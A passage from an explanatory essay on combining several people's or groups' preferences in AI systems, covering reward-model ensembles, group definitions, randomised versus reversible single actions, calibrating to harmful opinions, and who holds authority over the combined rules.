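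For the ensemble, suppose the data record only whether each operator would allow each power, and that two thirds allow each one. Three equally weighted reward models that copy the three operators match those shares. But a permissive model that allows everything, weighted two thirds, and a strict model that forbids everything, weighted one third, match them too. Halpern and colleagues propose removing extreme reward models by checking how often each disagrees with a randomly chosen person. That would not help here, because the permissive model disagrees with a random operator on 33% of the powers, compared with 44% for each operator's own rules.

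Even with the right three reward models, it matters how often the system draws one. If it draws a new model for every action, it allows each power with probability 2/3 and all three with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. Drawing once per task prevents this within a task, but across tasks the assistant could still read and forward a message on Monday under the first operator's rules and delete it on Tuesday under the second's.

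Lin and Brown's controller has the same problem, since it can switch skills at every step and there is no power that all three operators forbid. Drafting does better only because people can propose a rule not on the original list. All three operators' own rules satisfy "no more than two powers", so they could adopt it unanimously and then negotiate over which two.

### Which groups count?

Several of these methods need a list of groups, and changing the list changes the result. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can raise its influence without anyone changing their mind. If three perspectives have equal weight, each has a third of the total. Splitting one in two and weighting all four equally gives its supporters half.

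Max–min training can also neglect a minority within a group when the groups are few and large. When each person is a separate group, the person who is hardest to please determines the outcome, whether they have a vital interest at stake or just an unusual taste.

Weighting groups by their share of the population prevents the splitting problem but removes the extra protection for small groups. Halpern and colleagues avoid defining groups in advance, but their reward models may represent nobody. The objection is weaker when there are only a handful of operators, since each can be a group of one and say how much a rule matters to them.

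### When the system can take only one action

A chatbot can present three opinions about car-free streets, but an assistant deciding whether to delete a file has to choose one option. Deleting it 70% of the time because 70% of operators would is not a compromise for the other 30%. Sorensen and colleagues accept that random variation is undesirable where people need tight control over a system's behaviour, such as in customer support.

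The distribution can still inform the decision. The same option wins in a 95–5 split and a 55–45 split, but the second is a much better reason to ask first or choose a reversible action, such as archiving the file. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly favours reversible actions in its guidance for agents. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that one part of a system estimate what people think and that a separate, openly stated rule determine what to do about it.

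### Should a model reproduce harmful opinions?

If 5% of a population would give a harmful answer, a model that matches the population gives it to 50,000 of every million people who ask. Sorensen and colleagues reply that developers can first exclude answers outside a window of reasonableness, then match the distribution of those that remain. If 60% of people give one answer, 35% give another and 5% give the harmful one, excluding the harmful answer leaves a split of about 63% to 37%.

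This works if the harmful opinion is rare or clearly dangerous. But a minimum level of support will not exclude a harmful view that most people hold. Developers would need a separate safety rule for that, and the model's answers would then no longer match the population's views. Halpern and colleagues also doubt that calibration suits highly contested subjects, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

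Whether a system should express the harmful view depends largely on the system's purpose. A tool that predicts survey results should report that 5% of people hold the view, because leaving it out would mislead anyone relying on the prediction. A chatbot that gives advice has no such reason to express it.

### Who may combine the rules?

Whoever runs any of these mechanisms must still make decisions, such as how many groups to use, where to set the limits of the window or how to word a principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that public drafting, which looks like the most democratic option, is still a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. People outside the sample, including users in other countries, have no say.

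A partial reply in the same work is that the public can read and debate a written constitution far more easily than the choices of anonymous annotators. Seeing a rule does not mean consenting to it, but it lets people object to a particular sentence and propose another. Few of the training methods above allow this, since a person who loses out under a set of reward weights has no text to contest.

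Business partners can agree in advance on who has authority over an assistant, for example by requiring both signatures before it gains a new power. Users of a public chatbot have no such agreement with one another. For now, the company that trains the model decides how to combine their preferences, and users who dislike the result can complain or switch products.
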